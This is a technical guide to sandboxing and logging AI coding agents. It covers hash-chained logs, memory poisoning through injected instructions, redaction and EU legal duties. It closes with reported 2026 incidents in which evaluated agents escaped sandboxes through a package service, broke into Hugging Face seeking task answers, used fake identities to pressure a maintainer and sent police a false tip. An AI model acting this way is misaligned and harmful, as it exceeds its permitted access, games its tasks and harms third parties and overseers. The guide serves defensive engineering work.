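Scratch files should disappear with the session. Anthropic says its chat service gives each session a temporary filesystem, so there is no persistent workspace. On a developer's machine, Claude Code's scratch directory can last as long as the transcript, which is normally kept for 30 days. NVIDIA's red team recommends managing the lifetime of the whole sandbox so that code, intellectual property and secrets do not build up in it.

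Programs can rebuild their caches, so there is no need to keep them permanently. The simplest safe arrangement is to give every run a private cache and delete it afterwards. This wastes bandwidth when hundreds of runs need the same packages. An operator can instead download the packages in a separate job that runs no agent, then share them with every run as a read-only directory.

A program may not be able to use its ordinary cache if the directory is shared read-only. For example, pip turns off its cache if it can't write to the directory. An operator can instead share a directory of wheels, which are ready-made Python packages, and point pip to it with `PIP_FIND_LINKS`.

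Audit records should leave the sandbox as soon as each event happens. Transcripts are harder to handle because the harness needs a local copy to resume the session, while an investigator needs a copy that the agent couldn't change. When the whole agent runs inside one sandbox, its commands may be able to edit the local transcript, so the investigator's copy should come from events that the collector received during the session.

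### Append-only logs and hash chains

An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't let the writer change or delete old ones. Linux can mark a local file as append-only, but anyone with root access, including an attacker, can remove the mark. A log service on another machine gives stronger protection. The credential in the sandbox should only permit adding entries, and the people who run the agents should not administer the log.

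Hash chaining makes alterations detectable even if someone does gain write access to the log. Each entry gets a hash, or fingerprint, that covers its own text and the fingerprint of the entry before it:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ entry *n*)

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of text. The three entries below describe the package installation in the running example. Their fingerprints are invented and only four characters long, whereas SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64.

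| Entry | Previous fingerprint | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 14:03:03, `pip install` started | `0000` | `7c1e` |
| 2. 14:03:07, connection to `files.pythonhosted.org` allowed | `7c1e` | `b04a` |
| 3. 14:03:12, `pip install` ended | `b04a` | `e39d` |

If an intruder changes the hostname in entry 2, an auditor who recalculates that entry's fingerprint will no longer get `b04a` and so will detect the change. The intruder could replace entry 2's fingerprint, but entry 3 would then contain the wrong previous fingerprint. If the intruder recalculated entry 3 as well, the chain would be consistent again, but its final fingerprint would be different.

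The auditor can detect this only by comparing the final fingerprint with a copy of `e39d` stored somewhere the intruder can't reach. The auditor also needs that copy to detect the deletion of entry 3, since the first two entries form a valid chain by themselves. The log service should therefore send its latest fingerprint to a separate system at short intervals. An intruder who controls the log could still rewrite any entries added since the last copy.

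A hash chain can't reveal an event that nobody logged. If the harness had never recorded the connection, the log would contain only the start and end of the installation, and the fingerprints would still match. The chain also can't show whether an entry was true when the harness wrote it. To find a missing connection, the auditor needs an independent record, such as the egress proxy's log.

An append-only service should come first, because it prevents most changes. Adding hash chaining helps most when the auditor doesn't fully trust whoever runs the service.

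### Poisoned memory

Files that survive a session can carry an attack into the next one. Anthropic warns that an injected instruction may end up in an agent's memory, a mounted workspace, the saved state of a scheduled agent, or `CLAUDE.md`, a file of standing instructions for Claude Code. The agent then reloads the instruction each time it starts.

In the running example, the new package's documentation might contain a hidden instruction to remember a different download address for the project's packages. If the agent saves that address as a note, rolling back the project won't remove it, because Claude Code keeps its memory in the home directory. The next session loads the note along with genuine notes about the project.

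By default, Claude Code deletes the transcript after 30 days but keeps the memory until someone removes it, so a harmful note can outlast the only local record of which page it came from. Recording each change to memory in the outside audit log would preserve the link between the note and that page.

Codex's memory is off by default. If a user turns it on, Codex leaves out memories that have gone unused for 30 days when it combines memories. Another setting, `memories.disable_on_external_context`, is also off by default and keeps sessions that use outside material from producing memories. OpenAI lists MCP tool calls, web search and tool search as examples of outside material, but not a shell command that reads a package's documentation, so the setting may not help in the running example.

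Anthropic expects classifier checks of saved material at the start of a session to become more common. A classifier could still miss a note that looks like ordinary project advice. Preventing the agent from writing instructions that later sessions will load is a firmer defence. NVIDIA's red team recommends blocking all changes by the agent to files such as `CLAUDE.md`, with no option for the user to approve an exception.

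The drawback is that the agent has to relearn useful facts, such as how to start the project's test database. A developer can put these in a `CLAUDE.md` file that the agent can read but not change, which is better than automatic memory for unattended work. Automatic memory is reasonable for supervised work on familiar code if the developer reads the notes from time to time, since they are plain text files. Anthropic describes memory poisoning as a growing threat but gives no figures for how often it happens, so the case for these measures is based on how the files work.

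### Writable caches that link separate runs

A shared writable cache lets one run affect another. If harmful code in one run replaces a package in the cache, a later run may install the replacement, even if the two runs use separate virtual machines. A run that handles one customer's files could also leave a copy in the cache, where another customer's run can read it.

Lock files that include package hashes let an installer reject a file that doesn't match. They don't protect caches of compiled code or test results that have no list of expected hashes, so each run needs its own writable copy of those caches. A later section covers an incident at OpenAI that involved a shared package store.

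On a developer's laptop, two Codex sessions under one account can change each other's files in `/tmp`, because sandboxed commands can write there. Setting `exclude_slash_tmp` to true blocks these writes, but tools that write directly to `/tmp` will then fail. OpenAI's example development container keeps command history and Codex's configuration in persistent mounts. This is convenient for a developer who returns to the same project, but separate customers should never share those mounts.

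### A layout for the running example

Suppose the developer runs the whole of Claude Code in a container to fix the failing test. The project is the only existing host directory that the agent can change:

| Path in the container | Storage | Access | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/` | Container image | Read-only | Until the developer rebuilds the image |
| `/work` | Project directory on the host | Read and write | Permanent |
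| `/work/.git` | Project's git data | Read-only | Permanent |
| `/wheels` | Shared packages on the host | Read-only | Until the next scheduled rebuild |
| `/state` | New host directory for this run | Read and write | Until the developer has saved the transcript |
| `/home/agent` and `/tmp` | Memory | Read and write | Until the container stops |
| No path | Log service on another machine | Add entries only | Set by the log's owner |

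This command creates the layout. `PROJECT`, `WHEELS` and `RUN_STATE` hold the full paths of host directories, and the developer adds the network restrictions described earlier:

```bash
docker run -it --name fix-test --read-only \
  --user 1000:1000 --workdir /work --ulimit core=0 \
  --mount type=bind,src="$PROJECT",dst=/work \
  --mount type=bind,src="$PROJECT/.git",dst=/work/.git,readonly \
  --mount type=bind,src="$WHEELS",dst=/wheels,readonly \
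  --mount type=bind,src="$RUN_STATE",dst=/state \
  --tmpfs /home/agent:exec,uid=1000,gid=1000,mode=0700,size=2g \
  --tmpfs /tmp:exec,mode=1777,size=1g \
  --env HOME=/home/agent \
  --env CLAUDE_CONFIG_DIR=/state \
  --env PIP_FIND_LINKS=/wheels \
  agent-image
```

The agent creates a Python environment in `/home/agent` and installs the new package there. The `exec` option lets programs run from that directory, which compiled packages need. When the container stops, the package disappears, but the corrected source and the lock file remain in the project. If the project has a `.claude` directory or a `CLAUDE.md` file, the developer should mount them read-only too.

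The image should contain Claude Code's managed settings, which an administrator enforces. These can specify the event collector and turn off automatic memory. They override the project's settings, and the read-only root filesystem prevents the agent from changing them.

Every run needs a new `/state` directory, because an old one could carry over hooks or poisoned notes from an earlier run. The directory may also contain login credentials, so after the run the developer should save only the transcript and delete the rest. Organisations that need a separate kernel can separate the directories in the same way in a microVM, but the setup commands are different.

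### Checking that nothing went elsewhere

Before the agent starts, the developer can open a shell in a container with the same options and run two commands:

```bash
grep ' rw,' /proc/mounts
touch /usr/local/write-test
```

The first command lists the writable mounts, which should include `/work`, `/state`, `/home/agent`, `/tmp` and a few that the container system supplies, such as `/dev/shm`, which is also in memory. The second should fail with a read-only filesystem error. After the session, `docker diff fix-test` should list no changed files in the container's own layer.

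These commands don't cover files that programs on the host wrote. To find those, the developer can create a marker file before the session and search for newer files afterwards:

```bash
touch "$HOME/before-agent"
# run the agent, then:
find "$HOME" -xdev -type f -cnewer "$HOME/before-agent"
```

The `-cnewer` test uses the time when a file's data or attributes last changed, which a program can't set as easily as the ordinary modification time. The results should include only files in the project, files in the run's state directory, and files written by other open programs, such as a browser. This search also works for a process sandbox, which may not have a short list of writable mounts to inspect.

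On Linux, Docker's logs and the system's core dumps are usually outside the home directory, so an administrator has to search those locations separately. Neither search will find a file that a program created and deleted during the session. Detecting such files requires the live file monitoring described in the previous section.

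## How much should the logs record, and who should be able to read them?

A log detailed enough to explain an incident may contain the same passwords, customer data and source code that the sandbox protects, so someone who steals the log may not need to attack the sandbox. The developer in the running example therefore has to decide how much detail each record needs and who may read it.

### One tool call at four levels of detail

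Suppose the agent has installed the new package and runs the failing test again. The test needs a database password, so the agent includes it in the command. During the run, the package tries to contact `stats.example.net`, which isn't on the allowlist, and the proxy refuses the connection. A log could describe this call at four levels, each of which adds to the one above:

| Level | What the log adds | What an investigator can find out | What a thief gains |
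|---|---|---|---|
| Event only | 14:05:10, session 81, shell command, failed after 6.2 seconds, 3 KB of output | Which session was running a command when the proxy refused the connection | Who works when, and with which tools |
| Destination and path | Refused `stats.example.net`; read `/work/tests/data/ortiz_refund.json` | Which server and files the call involved, and whether it opened the cloud key | Names of servers, projects and customers |
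| Full command | `DB_PASSWORD=q7Lm2x pytest tests/test_refunds.py` | That the agent was running a test, so the connection probably came from code that the test loaded | The database password |
| Prompt and output | A request to fix the refund test, and an error message with a customer's name and bank details | What the developer asked for, and what the agent saw | Source code, customer data and any secret that a command printed |

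Here, the full command is enough reason to suspect the new package. The prompt would only confirm that the developer had not asked for the connection.

Harmless-looking paths can reveal a lot. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) gives the example of a path that names a company, an employee and, apparently, a planned layoff.

Even the briefest record of a tool call should include whether it succeeded. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) studied 45 sessions in which one developer used VS Code's Copilot agent for real work. Of the 3,548 file edits the agent requested, 40 failed or never finished. A log of requests alone would list those 40 as changes to the project.

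### The case for recording more

Summaries leave out why an agent acted. In Anthropic's test with the emailed prompt, a record of paths and destinations would show that Claude read `~/.aws/credentials` and contacted an outside server. A mistake by the model or an instruction hidden in a web page could leave the same record. A log that includes the prompt would show that an employee pasted in the instructions, so the security team could trace the email and search other employees' sessions for the same text.

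Summaries can also miss the misuse of a permitted channel. In the attack on Claude Cowork, the agent uploaded files to Anthropic's own service, which the proxy allowed. A copy of each request would have revealed the theft, but so would a short fingerprint of the credential in each request, which a proxy that decrypts traffic could log. Two different fingerprints in one session would have indicated a second account, and the log would contain neither the files nor the keys.

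Khan and K S built a log that stores no prompts, commands or output and replaces file paths with fingerprints. With it, they could still identify 24 pairs of sessions in which one session read files that the other had written. The log took up 20% as much space as the raw transcripts. It could show that the agent ran a check after an edit, but not whether the check passed. Recording each command's exit code would often fill that gap.

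### How often secrets reach the logs

In the raw transcripts from the same study, 1,326 of 102,233 records, from 16 of the 45 sessions, contained strings that looked like credentials. Such searches also match harmless text, but 208 of the matches had the format of a real token. These were copies of only five tokens, so cancelling the tokens would be far easier than finding and removing every copy.

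Of the 1,326 records that contained secrets, 44 were prompts from the developer, 654 were messages from the agent, and 628 were arguments of tool calls, because the agent repeated secrets and put them into commands. Leaving out the prompts would therefore have removed only about 3% of these records. These figures come from one developer and one product, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is elsewhere.

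*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) covers 6,708 agent sessions that people had published online. In 4.9% of them, the model's hidden reasoning contained at least one real sensitive item. The sessions from real users, not benchmarks, contained 62 API keys, 33 passwords and 24 access tokens. People have a reason to clean a session before they publish it, so private logs probably contain more sensitive items.

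Model providers encrypt the model's reasoning, so redaction software cannot remove secrets from it. Researchers found 704 private items in the reasoning from real users' sessions, and 64 of them did not appear anywhere in the visible conversation. Requests to clean up a session were a recurring cause of leaks, because the model listed the secrets in its reasoning while working out what to remove. Anyone who shares a session should delete the encrypted reasoning blocks entirely.

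Many credential leaks begin with ordinary debugging. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined 17,022 skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent, and found security issues in 520. Debugging output accounted for 73.5% of the leak patterns. The harness passes the model whatever a script prints, so one forgotten line of debugging code can put a key into the conversation and then into every log of it.

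A central log store gathers these leaks from every developer in the company, so its theft may expose everyone's sessions, not just one person's as with a stolen laptop. The company should protect the store as carefully as the most sensitive system its contents could give access to.

### Switches for prompts, commands and output

Once an administrator turns on telemetry export, separate settings control how much text the events contain. The table describes Codex in mid-2026 and Claude Code around version 2.1.287.

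| Setting | What it adds | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Codex: `log_user_prompt` | Prompts | Tool results include a snippet of output even when this is off |
| Claude Code: `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS` | Prompts | It also adds the model's replies unless `OTEL_LOG_ASSISTANT_RESPONSES` is 0 |
| Claude Code: `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` | File paths, web addresses and full commands | It adds paths and commands together |
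| Claude Code: `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT` | File contents and command output, in traces | It records no output from a tool call that raises an error |
| Claude Code: `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES` | The whole conversation | It reveals everything that the other switches hide |

Codex hides the prompt by default, but the refund test could still send the customer's bank details to the collector. OpenAI advises customers to treat tool arguments and output as sensitive and to redact them at the collector where possible. In Claude Code, a company that wants to log paths but not commands has to remove the commands itself.

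OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* also make it optional for a program to record what users send to a model. TrueFoundry, which sells software for managing AI systems, points out that the conventions leave retention, access and redaction to the operator.

An installer can undo these cautious defaults. The setup for LangWatch, a monitoring product, turns on four of Claude Code's settings for logging content, because its makers think the content makes a trace worth reading. After installing any monitoring tool, an administrator can check for this by running a command that contains a made-up password and then searching the log store for it.

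### Redaction before export

Redaction software replaces secrets with labels such as "API key" before a record leaves the machine, but it can only replace the secrets it recognises. Xia and Park tested one such method on 852 credentials planted in 200 synthetic sessions. It left 23.5% of them exposed, because some were split into pieces or inside longer strings. That is about one leak per session, so the rate probably depends on how many difficult cases they planted.

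Their own tool, which keeps track of each secret and looks for variants of it, leaked none of the 852. They designed both the tool and the test, so the tool may do worse on real logs. They also describe a case in which a list of running processes included an Azure key inside a shell expression. A scanner that searches for `api_key=` followed by a value could easily miss the key.

Rules that delete a named field can fail after an update. Claude Code 2.1.287 began to put the text of each prompt in two fields, `prompt` and `prompt_text`. A collector using a rule written for an earlier version would delete `prompt` but store `prompt_text`.

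It is usually better to redact the exported copy of the transcript than the live conversation. When Xia and Park replaced sensitive values in the live conversation with generic labels, agents completed only 2.5% of the test tasks because they no longer had the paths and names they needed. Redacting the exported copy doesn't affect the agent's work, but the original transcript stays on the developer's machine and needs its own protection.

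### Keyed hashes in place of values

A hash lets an investigator compare two values without reading either, but an ordinary hash protects short values poorly. A six-digit PIN has only a million possibilities, so a thief can hash all of them in moments and look for a match. Anthropic says it leaves the hash of an organisation's Claude Code settings out of its events by default because someone could recover a short policy by guessing.

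A keyed hash makes guessing much harder by including a secret key in the calculation:

*u* = HMACₖ(type ‖ value)

HMAC is a standard method for combining a key, *k*, with a hash function. The type indicates whether the value is a path, an email address or something else. The log might then contain `path:91c4` instead of the path to the refund file. If another session reads the same file, its record will contain the same code. An investigator who has the key can calculate the code for `~/.aws/credentials` and search for it, but a thief without the key can't test guesses this way.

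Xia and Park use a new key for each session, so nobody can match these codes across sessions. This protects privacy, but it also prevents an investigator from finding every session that read a particular file. A company could instead change the key once a month and store it in a separate system, but a thief who obtained both the key and the log could start guessing again.

Keyed hashes work well for paths and names but badly for commands. Adding a single space to a command changes the entire hash, and an investigator can identify a hashed command only by guessing its exact text and hashing the guess with the same key.

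### Separate encryption and controlled access

A company that needs prompts and output for investigations can store them separately from the events and encrypt them under a different key. The security team then works with the events every day and decrypts a session's prompts and output only when an event needs investigating.

Claude Code supports part of this arrangement. When `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES` is set to `file:` followed by a directory, Claude Code writes each full request to a local file and exports only the file's location. The company still has to encrypt the files, move them to a safe place and stop sandboxed commands from opening the directory.

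Encrypting each session's logs with a different key limits how much investigators can read in one investigation. Destroying the key also makes every encrypted copy of the session unreadable, including copies in backups. These benefits disappear if a triage agent or search index has permanent access to every key. If the company accidentally loses a key, it can no longer use that session's logs as evidence.

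Whenever someone decrypts a session, the system should record who did it, which session they opened and why. This discourages casual browsing and can reveal a stolen account, but only if someone reviews the entries. The access log can also collect secrets. If an investigator searches for a leaked password, the log should store a keyed hash of the search term instead of the password.

### Retention and legal holds

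Deleting content early leaves less for a thief to take, but some investigations need old sessions. When one session in Khan and K S's study read a file that another had written, the median gap was 8.8 days. A seven-day limit would have deleted the original conversation in more than half of those cases. Keeping prompts and output for thirty days seems a reasonable starting point, although no study has tested which period works best. The thirty days should start when the session ends, because one session in the study lasted about 43 days.

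A legal hold suspends deletion of records that an investigation or court case needs. Each hold should specify the sessions it covers, the person responsible and a review date. A hold on all agent logs can result in records being kept permanently despite a 30-day retention limit. A hold can't recover records that the system deleted before anyone noticed the incident.

Automatic deletion needs checking as well. Claude Code removes old transcripts only after someone starts it, so a laptop that nobody uses keeps them. Administrators can collect its `retention_sweep` event to see which machines have finished a clean-up. A missing event doesn't always indicate a fault, because Claude Code doesn't send one if the session ends before the clean-up finishes.

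### Logs that carry instructions

Investigators can accidentally expose other agents to an attack, as Anthropic's staff did when they posted the emailed prompt in Slack. The canary, a distinctive string they added to the discussion, can detect this exposure but not prevent it. Staff will see the string only if an agent repeats it somewhere they look, and by then the agent may have followed the prompt's instructions.

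A log of full prompts and output can expose a triage agent to an attacker's instructions without anyone posting them. Redaction software would leave those instructions in the log, because it looks for secrets.

Recording less text gives an attacker less room to plant instructions in the logs. An event with a time, a tool and a result can hardly contain instructions, though an attacker may control a file name or a hostname. If an agent has to read the full text, the company can use one that has no other tools and returns only fixed answers, such as "yes" or "no" to whether the session contacted an unlisted host. Anthropic notes that sub-agents can protect a main agent by passing on structured facts instead of raw text, but warns that the main agent may trust those facts too much. Fixed answers reduce this danger because they cannot contain a copied instruction, but an attacker may still cause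 a wrong answer.

People who need to discuss a working attack should store it in a restricted file that agents cannot open, and post only a reference to it.

### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires some organisations to keep logs, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits the personal data those logs may contain.

The logging duties in the AI Act apply to high-risk systems. The uses that the Act lists in Annex III include recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, according to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). An agent that fixes a failing test isn't high-risk for that reason alone, but one that ranks job applicants may be. Three articles matter most here:

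- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system. An employer must also inform workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

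Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can change the six-month minimum for keeping logs. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logging events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but it specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification. A good event log may therefore meet the requirement without recording full prompts and output.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that it moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and those sections contain all three articles. The duties begin in 2028 for high-risk AI in products that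 EU safety laws already cover.

Article 5 of the GDPR, which already applies to these logs, limits organisations to the personal data they need for a stated purpose and forbids keeping it in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires. Storing every prompt in case it proves useful would be hard to justify. Keyed hashes reduce the risk, but they are still personal data for a company that can link them back to a person. If someone steals a log that contains customers' data, the company normally has 72 hours to notify the regulator.

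A company can usually satisfy both laws by keeping events for months and deleting the text much sooner.

Logging an agent's activity also monitors the employee who uses it. Claude Code's events include the email address of a developer who signs in with a Claude account, and the timestamps show when that person was working. The company should tell employees what it records and why, and use the records only for that purpose. Some countries also require it to consult employee representatives. Using an AI system to rate developers from these logs could create another legal problem, because Annex III of the EU AI Act covers AI used to monitor and evaluate workers' performance.

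### A policy for a solo developer

The developer in the running example doesn't need a central log store. The following policy would be enough:

1. Keep Claude Code's transcripts for the default 30 days, and stop sandboxed commands from reading them.
2. Keep the proxy's decisions for 90 days. They show which hosts the agent contacted and contain no commands.
3. Leave telemetry export off.
4. If a command prints a credential, cancel the credential the same day instead of trying to clean the transcript.
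5. Before sharing a transcript, delete the encrypted reasoning blocks and search the rest for secrets.

*scan-for-secrets 0.1* (Willison, 2026) presents a tool that searches transcripts for secrets the developer supplies and for common encodings of them. The developer should run it in an ordinary terminal, because an agent running it could copy the secrets into a new transcript. The tool can't find secrets the developer forgets to supply, and someone still has to read the transcript for customers' names.

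### A policy for a company with regulated data

Suppose 200 developers at a European health insurer use Claude Code, and some of their test data comes from patients' records. The insurer could divide its records as follows:

| Record | Contents | Who can read it | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | Time, user, session, tool, result, host and proxy decision | Security team | 12 months |
| Commands and paths | Redacted commands, with keyed hashes for paths | Incident responders | 90 days |
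| Prompts, replies and output | Full text, encrypted with a separate key for each session | One incident responder and one privacy officer, acting together on a named case | 30 days |
| Access log | Who decrypted which session, and why | Internal auditors | 12 months |

Claude Code sends commands and paths in the same events as the results, so the insurer's collector has to separate them from the results before storing anything, and should redact the commands at the same time. Managers have no access to the records. The triage agent can read the events but holds no decryption keys.

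The insurer has to document why it needs to keep events for 12 months. A sound reason is that it may discover an intrusion long after it began. If the company also used an agent to set health insurance prices, a use listed in Annex III, a six-month minimum would apply from December 2027, and the 12-month period would exceed it. The insurer would still have to check that the logged events covered what Article 12 requires.

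Every three months, the security team should run a test session that prints a fake patient record and a fake password, then search every log store for both. They should appear only in the encrypted text. After 30 days, the team should check that nobody can decrypt that text any more.

Under this policy, if the insurer discovers an incident on day 40, it can identify the session, the hosts and the redacted commands, but it can no longer read what the developer asked for. That loss is acceptable when transcripts may contain patients' records. A company whose agents work only on public code could keep the full text for longer if it keeps credentials out of the sandbox.

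## What have real sandbox failures shown, and how can a sandbox be tested?

The health insurer uses a fake password to test whether its log stores leak. The sandbox also needs testing, because its owner may not notice a gap until an agent uses it. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each reported that agents under test had acted against real organisations. OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandbox, Anthropic's used an internet connection that was open by mistake, and AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access.

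### A package service with its own way out

OpenAI ran its cybersecurity evaluations in containers without direct internet access. Agents could install software through an internal package service, which did have internet access. By late May, agents had used flaws in this service to reach outside servers. In July, agents did so again during ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to OpenAI, they were looking for answers to the evaluation's tasks.

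The warnings began almost two months before OpenAI stopped the evaluation:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Around this date, a team saw an agent using the package service to exchange messages, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents kept misusing the service in June |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
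| 4–5 July | The package service failed, and responders found that agents had gained administrator access | OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | OpenAI reports no alert | Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt service, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity by accounts linked to the package service | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and connected it to the Hugging Face break-in the next day |

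On 27 June, the responders already knew that agents were using the package service to communicate and to reach other systems, but the run continued, so better detection alone would not have solved this problem. OpenAI is now defining which behaviour staff must escalate and who can pause an evaluation. A smaller organisation can use a one-sentence rule, for example that whoever is on call can stop any run that tries to cross its sandbox boundary.

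The repair in early July closed the routes that OpenAI knew about. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. Two days later, agents got out through a different flaw. On 19 July, other agents regained administrator access with key material that earlier runs had left in the service's cache. After a compromise like this, an operator should fix the flaw, replace every key the service held and discard its stored data.

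On 9 July, an agent replaced a trusted container image in the shared cache with one it controlled. OpenAI found no evidence that any other run used the replacement.

OpenAI's network controls did block an agent that had taken over the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect directly to the internet. The agent then went through the package service instead. Anyone who relies on a sandbox without internet access should therefore list every service the sandbox can reach, and find out what each of those services can reach.

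### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed the package service from its research containers, at first blocked all their outbound traffic, and made microVMs mandatory for these workloads. A microVM would not have prevented the whole incident, since agents had already taken over one virtual machine and still needed the package service to get out. The services around the sandbox also need isolation, because on 19 July agents used a publicly known kernel flaw to move from the package service's container to the machine running it.

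For high-risk code, OpenAI now has two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster's infrastructure. If an agent gets past the first, the second should still block the connection. This works only if the agent cannot change both layers with the same stolen credential. On 19 July, agents used stolen credentials to create public entry points into OpenAI's cloud network, so OpenAI is also adding controls that stop workloads from changing their own network boundaries.

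The secrets that agents read that day included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. Monitoring is a weak second defence if an intruder can find its credentials in the system it monitors, so those credentials belong in a separate store.

OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what to look for. People also received warnings in May and June, but the evaluations continued.

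### An open connection that nobody had checked

OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to search its own cyber evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of those runs, Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

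The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test environment, had left internet access open, so Claude could get online without breaking out of the environment.

In four runs, Claude attacked a real company because the company's domain name matched the fictional target's name, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the registry in the running example, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed the intrusion. The earliest of these incidents happened in April.

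Anthropic says that checking all internet access paths beforehand could have revealed the problem sooner. The simplest check is to try connecting to an outside server. This test has to run on every machine the agent can use, because machines that Claude accessed during the exercise also had live internet access. A test run only in the agent's own container could have found the connection blocked while another machine still had access.

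The review missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic found while preparing transcripts for an outside evaluator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the AI agent that did the searching had overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

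A complete record of outbound connections, kept outside the sandbox, would have made much of this search unnecessary because it would have listed the runs that contacted outside servers, whatever the transcripts contained.

The fourth incident also exposed a fault in the harness. Claude accidentally made its target unreachable, so it could not finish the task. It tried to end the run with the stop command, but the command was misconfigured and did not work. Claude tried to give up seven more times, and during the same run it broke into a third party's machine. A command that lets an agent stop is a safety control and needs to be tested.

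Anthropic later ran its monitors on the three incidents from the July report. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and the auto mode classifier would have blocked two of the three. A monitor that reviewed the model's reasoning afterwards missed the PyPI case because it relied on Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A monitor that checks destinations against a fixed list avoids this error because it doesn't use the model's reasoning.

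Misconfiguration may also be more common than escape. Anthropic checked recent internal evaluations run in its own sandbox tools and found no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

### Internet access granted on purpose

AISI tests what advanced models can do, including whether they could carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026, it ran seven models 122 times on simulated networks. It isolated the agents in virtual machines but gave them open internet access so they could download tools. It also switched off the filters that model developers use to block cyberattacks.

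According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

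Nothing broke out of the virtual machines, and AISI saw no attempt to do so. Testing whether the sandbox blocked forbidden connections would not have revealed a fault, because AISI had not forbidden any connections. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Permission to use the internet should therefore expire when the operator changes to a stronger model.

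The agents acted between 25 and 28 July, and nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour.

AISI is adding live monitoring and finer network controls to its cyber tests, and staff now have to justify internet access each time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open access is no longer standard in these tests. An allowlist of download sites would have met much of the original need. But the agent posted its malicious code on GitHub, a common source of tools, so AISI would also have needed to let agents download from GitHub without letting them post there.

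Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes later cases from more ordinary work, in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites, exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the cases it has found far less severe than the earlier incidents and says they had minimal impact.

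One evaluation asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to work through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, the model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later, and the police department called the delay unacceptable.

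Anthropic has suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, Anthropic's new blocking tools stopped every reported case in tests. The result is modest because Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like. A proxy that allowed only requests to read pages would probably have blocked the police tip without having to detect that it was a mistake, because websites normally receive forms through POST requests.

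### How far these cases apply to ordinary work

Unlike in ordinary use, the models in the cyber evaluations had been told to attack something, and they ran with reduced safeguards so that testers could measure their full abilities. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI's production harness and system prompt could cut that rate to less than a hundredth. Anthropic likewise says that the cyber safeguards on its public model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents in its July report. The number of incidents in these evaluations therefore cannot predict how often an agent will misbehave during ordinary work such as fixing a failing test.

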